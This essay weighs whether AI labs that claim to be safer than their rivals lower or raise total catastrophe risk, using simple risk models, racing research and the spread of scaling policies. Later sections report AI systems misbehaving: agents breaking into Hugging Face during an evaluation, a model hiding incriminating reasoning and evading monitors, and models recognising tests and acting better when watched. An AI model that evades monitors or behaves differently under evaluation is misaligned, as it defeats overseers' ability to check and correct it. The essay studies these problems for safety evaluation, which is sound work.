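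More recently, Jacob Coxon spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and announced on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani reports that Coxon thinks both care more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. Two current Anthropic employees responded in agreement. Coxon didn't claim that the companies were equally dangerous, but he thought neither was safe enough, and that matters more than which one is safer.

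The curse applies to Coxon too. Thousands of people work at these companies, and any of them can resign and warn the public, so the warnings we hear will tend to come from the most alarmed. His statement is better evidence that a well-informed person can reach this conclusion than that most of his colleagues share it. Anthropic can also answer that it had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". But Coxon was giving up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world, while a founder who decides that his company is the safe one gets to keep it.

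None of these reasons for doubt shows that a particular developer is wrong. An overconfident driver may still be the best on the road, and a billionaire's company may still be the safest. In the example of the thousand possible founders, one in ten would have run a safer laboratory than the leader. Among those who went ahead, the share was one in six, even after money had swayed half of the others. So a founder's belief that he is safer is some evidence that he is, though in that example he is five times as likely to be wrong as right.

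## When a safer entrant lowers total risk and when it raises it

A founder can be right that his company is safer than its rivals and still make a catastrophe more likely by starting it. The rivals may hurry to stay ahead of the newcomer, or they may copy its precautions. Its AI may replace theirs or simply join it. Four quantities capture most of this:

- *p*, the risk of catastrophe from the incumbents' AI if the entrant stays out
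- *p*′, the risk from the incumbents' AI once the entrant has joined them
- *q*, the risk from the entrant's own AI
- *w*, the chance that the entrant builds first

Nobody can measure any of these at present, so all the percentages in the examples are illustrative.

### When only the first system matters

In 2015 Altman and Musk wrote about AGI as a prize that one laboratory would win. If the first system really did settle the matter, perhaps because its owner could stop anyone from building a second, the total risk after entry would be

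*wq* + (1 − *w*)*p*′.

Entry makes the world safer if this comes to less than *p*. If competition makes the incumbents more dangerous, so that *p*′ is higher than both *p* and *q*, that happens only when

*w* > (*p*′ − *p*) / (*p*′ − *q*).

The numerator is the harm the entrant does by provoking its rivals. The denominator is how much safer the world is if the entrant, rather than a rival, builds first.

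Suppose the incumbents' risk is 20%, competition from an entrant raises it to 25%, and the entrant's own risk is 10%. The entrant is half as dangerous as the incumbents were before it arrived, but it lowers total risk only if it has a better than one in three chance of building first. With a one in five chance, it raises total risk from 20% to 22%. If the entrant drops safeguards to keep up and its own risk rises to 18%, it is still safer than the incumbents were before it arrived, but it now needs more than about a 71% chance of building first to lower total risk.

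The table shows the chance an entrant would need in other cases, if the incumbents' risk was 20% before it arrived.

| Incumbents' risk after entry | Entrant's risk 5% | Entrant's risk 10% | Entrant's risk 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 12% | 17% | 50% |
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 71% |
| 30% | 40% | 50% | 83% |

At most two developers can each have a better than one in three chance of being first, and only one can have a 71% chance. So even if every developer's claim to be safer were true, a universal principle that allowed entry only when it lowered total risk would exclude most of them.

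A company that raised total risk by entering can still make that risk lower by staying than by leaving. In the same example, if the entrant with the one in five chance leaves and its rivals don't slow back down, the risk is 25%, compared with 22% if it stays.

### When every system adds its own risk

The first system might not settle anything. If each system is an independent danger, whichever comes first, the total risk is

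1 − (1 − *p*′)(1 − *q*).

Adding a 10% entrant to a 20% incumbent then gives a total of 28%, even if the incumbent doesn't change its behaviour. If competition pushes the incumbent to 25%, the total is 32.5%. The total rises even though the entrant is safer, because the incumbent's system is still there. The entrant keeps the total at 20% only if its presence cuts the incumbent's risk from 20% to (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*), or about 11%.

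Total risk rises further as more companies follow the same reasoning. If five entrants with a 10% risk each join the original incumbent with its 20% risk, the total comes to about 53%, even though each entrant can truthfully say it is half as risky as the incumbent.

Real cases probably fall between these two models. An entrant might displace the incumbent's system, so that the incumbent never builds it, or might only add another system. If the incumbent's risk stays at 20% and the entrant's is 10%, entry lowers the total risk when the chance of displacement is above 44%. If competition raises the incumbent's risk to 25%, that chance has to be above 56%.

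Independence is also an assumption, and it may be too pessimistic. If both companies use the same training methods and the entrant's AI would go wrong only if the incumbent's did too, adding it leaves the risk at 20%. A careful developer's AI might even reduce the danger from other systems, for instance by finding security holes before a careless company's AI can exploit them. That would lower *p*′, but *p*′ would have to fall a long way to offset the entrant's own risk.

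There is more evidence that Anthropic takes sales from its rivals than that it keeps them from building systems. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reports that its emphasis on safety is helping it win over big businesses, many of which prefer its Claude models to OpenAI's. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report, says that OpenAI responded to a powerful update to Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code in late 2025 by redoubling its work on business software and moving more resources into its own coding product, Codex. A customer who switches to Claude gives Anthropic money and influence, but the risk from OpenAI's next model remains.

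### How competition changes the incumbents

Much therefore depends on whether *p*′ is higher or lower than *p*. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (technical report 2013, journal version 2016), presents the best-known model of the question. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

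Each team in the model values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's safe victory depends on its enmity, *e*. When *e* is 0, a rival's safe victory is as good to the team as its own, and when *e* is 1, it is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams, no team knows its own skill or its rivals', and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its choice alone, each team's safety level is μ/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If μ is 2 and enmity is 1, two teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. With three teams the risk is 33%, with four it is 50%, and with five it is 60%. Even teams that aren't careless by nature cut back on safety as rivals join, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so has less to lose by taking risks.

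Greater enmity between teams raises risk as much as adding more teams does. Four teams with an enmity of 0.5 take full precautions, as do two teams with an enmity of 1. This is awkward for companies founded on the competitor-baseline argument, because a founder who thinks a rival's victory would be a disaster has an enmity close to 1. Even if he is right about the rival, his belief gives him a reason to take more risks, and a rival who thinks the same of him has the same reason.

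Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that information about skill makes the race more dangerous. If two teams with an enmity of 1 know how skilled they both are, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. When μ is 2, this knowledge raises the average risk from zero to about 42%. The dangerous information in their model is about who is ahead, so the result doesn't count against Altman's suggestion that companies tell each other more about their safety work. In practice, though, it is hard to share safety work without revealing who is ahead, because a company that explains how it tests its newest AI system also reveals that it has one.

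The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, all of which can punish a careless company. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that these pressures normally give companies good commercial reasons to make safe products. They think these reasons are weaker in AI, where buyers can't easily tell how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. Competition weakens these reasons further if being first is valuable.

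Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants to a market can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that in some industries these advantages outweigh those of being first. They describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases. AI development may also be a race with no finish line, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. The further ahead the leader is in such a race, the less reason it has to give up safety for speed.

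They name five things that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety:

- trust between the developers
- large shared gains if everyone cooperates
- small losses for a company that cooperates when others don't
- small gains for a company that cheats
- large shared losses if nobody cooperates

A company whose founding story is that its rivals can't be trusted starts without the first of these. Daily Sabah recounts that when the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked the technology executives on stage at a summit in February 2026 to join hands, Altman and Amodei refused, though they were standing next to each other. By September they were publicly agreeing about the need to slow down, so personal dislike isn't decisive, but it can't make their promises to each other easier to believe.

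Countries can provoke each other in the same way. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that if the United States tries to reach AGI first, it could start a race to the bottom on safety. They also think China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American company that justifies its speed by pointing to China should also ask whether that speed makes China go faster.

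### An experiment on falling behind

These arguments concern what rational companies would do. To see how people behave, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 338 people online and paired them to play rival companies racing to develop a technology (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026).

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so games lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

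A player who won or tied could suffer a setback at the finish and lose everything they had earned in the task. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time and won had a 30% chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their two main predictions, and neither came true. People in the 90% group chose Unsafe about as often as people in the 60% group, and a separate test of each person's willingness to take risks didn't predict how they played. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions players made from the second round on. The clearest was that people copied their opponents. For a player who was level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice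 as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The result in the title is less secure. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind chose it more often. This effect was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048, where *p* measures how easily chance could produce the result) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, a larger lead slightly raised that player's odds of choosing Unsafe again. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers on average, which isn't surprising because Unsafe is faster.

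Players who were behind may not have been afraid, either. A player who lost couldn't suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could choose Unsafe for the higher payment at almost no risk. A company behind in AI would be in a similar position if others would blame the leader for a disaster, but not if the disaster would kill everyone.

The experiment also didn't test what happens when a new company joins a race. Everyone played against exactly one rival, never alone, so there is no measurement of *p* to compare with *p*′. The results do suggest that careless conduct spreads from one competitor to another, and that careful conduct does too, since players were more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had chosen it. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players using four simple strategies. When the maximum risk was 90%, the most successful strategy was to start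 Safe and then copy the opponent, but at 10% it was to always choose Unsafe.

### One careful leader or many competitors

If competition makes every developer more dangerous, one responsible leader might be safer than several companies that each try to be responsible. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly because they are expensive to train but very cheap to supply to each additional customer. It also argues that a company with few competitors may take more account of its systems' risks, including accidents and malicious use, while competitive pressure could lead companies to release products sooner and invest less in safety research.

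If competition raises the leader's risk, that is an argument against entry even by a safer company. Suppose the leader would carry a risk of 12% without a rival and 25% with one. An entrant with a risk of 10%, lower than the leader's in either case, would still need at least an 87% chance of building first to lower total risk.

The argument depends on the leader using its lead for safety. The leader could also use it to make profits or get further ahead, and without competitors the public would have no example of a developer doing better. Vipra and Korinek list other dangers of concentration. If the whole economy uses one model, a single flaw can do damage everywhere at once. A monopolist can also raise prices, increase inequality and capture its regulators. Vipra and Korinek therefore want authorities to keep the market open to new entrants and regulate the leading developers somewhat like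 public utilities. People who fear a dictatorship more than an accident will value competition even if it makes accidents more likely, as OpenAI's founders did when they set out to stop Google from winning alone.

### Whether Anthropic hurried ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is the best-documented case in which a safety-focused entrant may have sped up a rival. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic reached OpenAI in mid-November, and that Altman then told his staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One of the four recalled the order as "we got to ship this in two weeks". According to Daily Sabah, OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023.

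Earlier reporting supports the timing. Roose (2023), in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, reported that in mid-November an executive told surprised employees to release a free chatbot in two weeks, after they had spent the year working towards GPT-4. But Anthropic may not have been the only cause. Willison (2025) quotes a February 2023 *Forbes* article reporting that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot the previous autumn in favour of products for particular fields, then returned to the idea in November after those products failed to catch on inside the company, when the image generator Stable Diffusion was attracting attention.

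Both accounts could be true. OpenAI may have had several reasons to release a chatbot soon, and the rumour may have led it to do so in two weeks. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited for GPT-4, Anthropic brought ChatGPT forward by about three and a half months. If OpenAI would otherwise have left the chatbot unreleased, the effect was larger.

The difference matters a great deal in the first of the two models. Suppose that each year of preparation lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, and that Anthropic's own risk is 10%. If Anthropic brought the whole field forward by three and a half months, it raised the incumbents' risk from 20% to about 21.5%, and it needs a 13% chance of building first to offset that increase. If it brought the field forward by two years, the incumbents' risk rose to 30%, and it needs a 50% chance. Both required chances are too low, because a shorter timetable would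 also leave Anthropic less time to make its own systems safe.

Anthropic had been trying to avoid this. It trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, co-wrote a 2023 paper that praised this decision as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. If the four people who spoke to Reuters are right, holding Claude back wasn't enough. A capable competitor can speed up its rivals just by existing, because they have to guess when it will act.

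Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have put pressure on each other. Three people told Reuters that Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models around the end of 2024 after he saw OpenAI's early success with them. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially filed to sell shares, and OpenAI followed a week later. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI evaluation company Arena, told Reuters that when either company releases something, people expect the other to follow soon.

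### The charge that Anthropic's founders were accelerators

One critic of Anthropic argues that its founders had been speeding up AI since before the company existed. At OpenAI, Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of the model behind ChatGPT. In January 2020, he and other future founders of Anthropic published a scaling-laws paper showing how predictably language models improve with more data, computing power and parameters. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book *Empire of AI* that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues argued for going more gradually.

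In her account, Amodei reasoned that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that researchers would have time to make it safe before a careless rival caught up. But OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. A careful team built first and didn't get the benefit, because other people decided when to release the model. This makes *w* less valuable than it looks, since building first lowers the risk only if the careful people keep control of what they build.

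According to Hao, GPT-3 also led DeepMind to put more resources into language models, while the leaders of Google and Meta held back until ChatGPT came out. The critic takes this as evidence that the technology wasn't bound to arrive on anything like the same timetable, and guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

This is a serious charge against the founders, but much of it concerns what they did at OpenAI. GPT-3 existed before Anthropic did, so its effect on risk is already included in *p*, the risk when Anthropic was founded, and can't be an effect of Anthropic's entry. That history still bears on how far to trust Amodei's judgement about racing, because he had already acted on the theory that careful people should get ahead, and it had gone badly. The evidence about Anthropic itself is thinner. In 2023 Anthropic told investors that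 it planned a model ten times as capable as the most powerful then available, and in 2024 it was early to release an AI that could operate a computer. The critic concedes that none of Anthropic's early releases was a major advance on what competitors offered, and that it has been less reckless than OpenAI.

One of Anthropic's first investors replied to the critic online. The investor thought the founders would have raised as much money from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, and that declining to invest wouldn't obviously have made the world better. Profits from the investment could also pay for safety research elsewhere. The investor conceded that investing signals approval, and that it is hard to tell whether such decisions do more good than harm.

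That is a fair defence of one investment but not of Anthropic, because it assumes the company would have existed anyway. If money was so easy to find, the founders' decision mattered more than any investor's, and the founders could have chosen differently.

Another participant made a better case for the founders. If everyone who worries about AI refuses to work at the frontier, only those who worry least will remain, and the participant thought the harm from this would outweigh the benefit of a small delay. So *p* might have been higher if Amodei and his colleagues had left AI altogether. But they could also have stayed at OpenAI, and by leaving together they removed some of its most safety-conscious leaders. Departures like these to start a safer company can make the old company more dangerous even if it doesn't speed up.

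An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 rejected the critic's account, called Hao an unreliable source on the company, and said that non-public information, which outsiders can't check, supported a more favourable view. The interviews Reuters reported are stronger evidence of acceleration than anything in the critic's case about Anthropic, but they show only that one product arrived months earlier, not that the whole field moved forward by years.

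### The race to the top

Anthropic's answer is the race to the top, its hope that rivals will copy its safeguards. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, published a list of Anthropic's recent actions and asked what kind of company it was. Amodei defended the strategy in a reply that the blogger thezvi reproduced. He said the company had held it for years, and that he had "learned repeatedly" that it works far better if the company pursuing it is at the frontier.

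Calvin's list also included a blunter version. He wrote that after the White House accord on AI safety, Anthropic had commented that "you can't do safety from second place", but he didn't name the speaker. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Trump published the accord, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September with the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to thezvi, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the comment and two other items on the list better.

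The remark is hard to reconcile with the strategy. If the race to the top works, *p*′ is lower than *p*, and in the model where only the first system matters, a safer entrant then lowers the total risk whatever its chance of winning. If its example cuts the incumbents' risk from 20% to 18%, for instance, the total risk falls by 2 percentage points even when the entrant is certain to lose. The entrant needs to come first only if its example fails and it has to offset the risk from the competition it has added.

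Amodei's own version is more careful, because a company can be at the frontier without leading. Rivals have little reason to imitate a laboratory that nobody buys from, and they could dismiss its precautions as too expensive for a serious competitor. But a stronger position also puts more pressure on rivals to hurry. Anthropic would therefore do the most good if it were close enough to the front for rivals to copy it, but not so far ahead that they rush to catch up.

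If customers prefer safer models, a safer entrant's rivals have to improve to win them back, and Anthropic's success with businesses suggests that some customers do. But as Askell and colleagues point out, markets reward only the safety that buyers can see and care about. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data, but it has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon. Anthropic's caution has also given its rivals a selling point. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei says Anthropic blocks so many biology questions that competitors advertise their own models as more permissive.

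Anthropic's influence on what other companies say is easier to see, as in rivals' support for Amodei's September essay. But three days after he published it, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. Those talks must have started before the essay, so it can't have caused them, though Anthropic may have helped bring them about in other ways. Altman also said that week that the companies would pace themselves safely without regulation, which was only part of what Amodei had asked for.

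### Whether rivals copied Anthropic's scaling policy

The spread of scaling policies is the best test of the race to the top. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising not to train or release models with certain dangerous capabilities until it had matching safeguards. OpenAI published a similar policy, its Preparedness Framework, that December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published policies or drafts in February 2025.

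Anthropic was first and the others came later, as its theory predicts, but it hadn't invented the idea alone. The evaluation group ARC Evals, later called METR, had been developing it and urged every laboratory to adopt it. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC Evals' parent organisation and worked on the idea, had recently become a trustee of the body Anthropic set up to help choose its board. A May 2023 paper by researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had also recommended testing models for dangerous capabilities before training or releasing them. Rivals that shared this research might have reached similar policies without Anthropic's example.

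Governments were also asking for safety policies. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish theirs, and it listed responsible capability scaling first among its recommended practices. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The timing of the four policies published in February 2025 fits that deadline much better than it fits Anthropic's announcement seventeen months earlier. Google DeepMind published its framework only days before the Seoul meeting.

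OpenAI is the most plausible case of copying, since it was Anthropic's closest rival and followed within three months, but the British request came in between. Meta and xAI would probably not have acted when they did without the Seoul promise. But the governments were asking for something a working company had already agreed to, which made it harder for others to call it impossible. Anthropic probably led developers to adopt these policies sooner and influenced their form, though most large developers would have published something similar within a year or two under pressure from governments and researchers.

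Anthropic did this while it trailed OpenAI, which Vipra and Korinek recorded as the clear market leader in mid-2023. Anthropic took about three years to catch up. The clearest success of the race to the top therefore came when Anthropic was in second place or lower.

A published policy makes a rival safer only if it changes what the rival trains or releases, and Anthropic has since weakened its own policy. Suppose four incumbents each carry a risk of about 5.4%, for a combined risk of 20%, and an entrant with a 10% risk joins them. If the risks are independent, all four incumbents would have to cut theirs to about 2.9% to keep the total at 20%. If the entrant persuades only one of them to do so and the others don't change, the total rises to about 26%.

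## What evidence a claim to be safer would require

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and called it the company's most aligned model. As evidence, it cited a new test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures how often it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and that Astra never did. Outsiders could check this claim, but it compares two OpenAI models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI is safer than other developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the kind of safety report developers publish with each major model, likewise compares the model with other Claude models.

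The competitor-baseline argument depends on a comparison between companies. Differential safety is the difference in risk, on a stated measure, between one developer's conduct and systems and those of a named rival. In the earlier example of a 15% and a 30% chance of catastrophe, the differential safety is 15 percentage points. Nobody can observe those two probabilities, so a developer has to find evidence that could substitute for them.

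### What the comparison has to specify

"We are the safest AI company" is too vague to test. A developer could instead say that in November 2026 its most capable released model went outside its authorised scope in 2% of 2,500 test tasks, while company B's did so in 4%. This claim includes a measure, a comparison and a date, so readers can see that it doesn't cover help with biological weapons and may no longer hold when either company releases its next model.

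The two models should also be about equally capable. A model that can't find security flaws will never misuse them, however careless its maker. But if we compared only equally capable models, a developer would get no credit for deciding not to build a more dangerous one. A fair comparison therefore covers both how the companies' models behave at similar capability and how much risk each company's most capable system poses now.

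Test conditions matter as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company ran its main safety tests without the additional safeguards that protect the finished product. It also warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because OpenAI's policies, graders and datasets change. If OpenAI can't reliably compare its own scores from one card to the next, comparing them with Anthropic's is not a sound basis for calling either company safer.

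Someone other than the developer making the claim has to measure safety. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies. Outside evaluators also need similar access to each company. Suppose two developers each have 20 serious faults, and evaluators find 80% of them at the company that gives them internal access and 20% at the one that offers only its public product. The evaluators will report 16 faults at the first company and four at the second.

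Released products are only part of the risk. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents that no customer was using broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since added stricter controls on training and internal use, including monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a model's work. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, lists unsanctioned deployment, including inside the company, among the main obstacles to such a scheme. The proposal would involve a regulator before training begins.

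A developer that justifies its existence by pointing to its rivals' faults must also account for its effect on them, since a safer entrant can raise total risk by making them hurry. It should state in advance what findings would make it withdraw the claim and what findings would make it stop training or release. Otherwise it can explain away each bad result. These findings may be very different, since a company that is no longer the safest may still be right to stay at the frontier.

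### Policy, effort, behaviour and harm

Developers offer four kinds of evidence for their safety, and often don't distinguish between them. The easiest to produce is a stated policy. A policy records what a company has promised, so outsiders can object when the company breaks the promise. It can't show that the company does what it promised, and the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its scaling policy.

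Effort on safety is harder to fake, but it is only an input to safety. According to Wang and Soni of Reuters, Anthropic said in September 2026 that safety work took up about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. Its prospectus didn't disclose how much it spends on safety research. A share like this can support a claim about priorities if rivals publish theirs and everyone counts the same work as safety. But 6% of a large budget may support more research than 20% of a small one, and neither figure shows whether the research succeeded. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

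Measurements of how models behave come closer to the risk itself. They support claims about the behaviour tested, in conditions like those of the test. In November 2026 Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests can miss what happens as a conversation develops. A model may refuse a dangerous request and then grant it after the user rephrases it several times.

Safety scores can also improve while the monitors behind them become less reliable. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when researchers told it to. Fewer flags mean better behaviour only if the monitors still catch the same share of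 misbehaviour. OpenAI responds that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests that instruct the model to evade, and that its other tests also found fewer violations. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both results.

Harm that has already occurred is the hardest evidence to dismiss, but a raw count of incidents can mislead. If one company has 20 incidents among 100 million users and another has five among 10 million, the second company's rate is two and a half times as high. A company that investigates thoroughly will also find incidents that a careless one misses. Incident counts adjusted for use and disclosure can support a claim about how often a company's systems have caused a given kind of harm, but they are much weaker evidence about harms that haven't happened yet.

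### Why nobody can count catastrophes

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of failing in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean record with 95% confidence, set this expression equal to 0.05. The answer is close to

*p* = 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. At a rate of one in a million, a model that performs a hundred million tasks a day would fail a hundred times a day.

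The value of Astra's perfect score therefore depends on how many trials OpenAI ran. With 100 trials, the true failure rate could be up to about 3%, and with 1,000, up to 0.3%. Either would be a large improvement on 48%. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its system card to explain that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

A record without catastrophes is much weaker evidence, because there have been so few trials. If we treat each year of a company's life as one trial, five years without a catastrophe rule out, at 95% confidence, only annual risks above about 45%. A developer with an annual risk of 1% has a 95% chance of getting through five years without one, but a developer with an annual risk of 20% still has a 33% chance.

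Comparing two developers takes even more data. If their true failure rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of trials needed on each side is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Evaluators need about 2,300 trials of each company's model to tell a rate of 1% from one of 2%, and about 235,000 to tell one in 10,000 from two in 10,000. These numbers of trials limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are equal (z = 1.96) and give an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real (z = 0.84).

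Detecting even a large difference in the risk of catastrophe, 15% for one developer and 30% for another, would take about 120 trials of each. Each trial would be a whole world in which that developer built AGI. Aviation regulators have far more data to work with. *Certified Safe* puts American commercial traffic at more than ten million flights a year.

Anyone who wants to compare catastrophic risk has to use proxies, such as how often models break rules in simulations, how long safeguards hold out against skilled attackers, or how many near misses a company has had. A proxy helps only if it rises and falls with the risk. A model that rarely breaks rules on ordinary tasks could still do something disastrous in a rare situation that no test covered.

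The trials must also be independent, and often they aren't. Willison quotes an Anthropic system card on a suite of tests in which models could attempt blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime. The suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios. If a model reacts the same way to every variant of a scenario, a thousand trials provide little more evidence than three would.

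### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic didn't report full results from that suite for its model Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness, a term that doesn't imply consciousness. This ability undermines proxies because a model may behave better in a test it recognises than in real use.

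*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model was given 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. Of the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest.

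This makes it harder to compare developers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 83%, so one company's model may recognize the same safety test more easily than the other's. But Li and colleagues tested this ability only by asking models to use it, so they didn't find out whether models use it unprompted. They also had trouble making their own comparison fair, because questions that brought out the ability in one model could work little better than chance on another, and every model they checked judged records produced by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use.

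Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) show in *The Evaluation Differential* how far such behaviour could distort a result. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases, below a safety limit of 10%, but in 25% of cases in real use. Suppose a rival's model schemes in 8% of cases in both settings. The first model would look safer in tests, though it would scheme about three times as often as its rival in real use. Running more trials would only make evaluators more confident in the wrong answer, because the error is a bias and doesn't average out.

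Tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If a model does something dangerous in a test, it is capable of doing it, whether or not it recognised the test. But evaluators can't infer from a low rate of deception in tests that the rate is low in use, because a model might suppress deception when it recognises a test.

Researchers can try to measure the distortion by suppressing a model's internal signals of test awareness. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, it found modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's caution that the model may rely partly on test awareness to recognise misuse. If so, the suppression would have removed a safeguard that also works in real use.

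cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, showed internal signs that test awareness had shaped a choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little idea of whether this made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is, or by how much.

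Anthropic can reply that it looks for test awareness and publishes what it finds, and that a company that never looked would have nothing embarrassing to report. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the problem "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research also found test awareness in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

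### The American law on less harmful tobacco

Cigarette companies once sold "light" and "mild" brands to people who worried about their health. Machines measured less tar in the smoke, but many smokers inhaled more deeply or smoked more, and got little or no benefit. In 2009 Congress added section 911 to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section bars companies from marketing a tobacco product as less harmful than others without an order from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowing it, and treats the words "light", "mild" and "low" as such claims.

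The law (govinfo, *Modified risk tobacco products*) requires a company to prove that its product, "as it is actually used by consumers", both significantly reduces harm and the risk of disease to individual tobacco users and benefits the health of the population as a whole, including people who don't use tobacco.

A product can pass the first part and fail the second. Suppose a nicotine pouch does a tenth of the harm of smoking. If 1,000 smokers switch to it, the population avoids the harm of 900 smokers. If the pouch also attracts 9,000 people who would never have used tobacco, the harm to them cancels that gain. The FDA must therefore consider who will start using the product and who will switch to it instead of quitting. It must also compare the product with approved treatments for nicotine dependence.

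In June 2026 the agency applied these rules to 20 varieties of ZYN, a brand of nicotine pouch. The company could now advertise that using ZYN instead of cigarettes lowers the risk of six named conditions, including lung cancer and heart disease. FDA's *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of MRTPAs* (2026) sets out the evidence. Of the 42 harmful or potentially harmful chemicals covered by laboratory tests, 36 were at levels too low to quantify. In a study of 198 Swedish adults, pouch users' blood and urine markers of exposure resembled those of people who used no tobacco and were consistently lower than smokers'.

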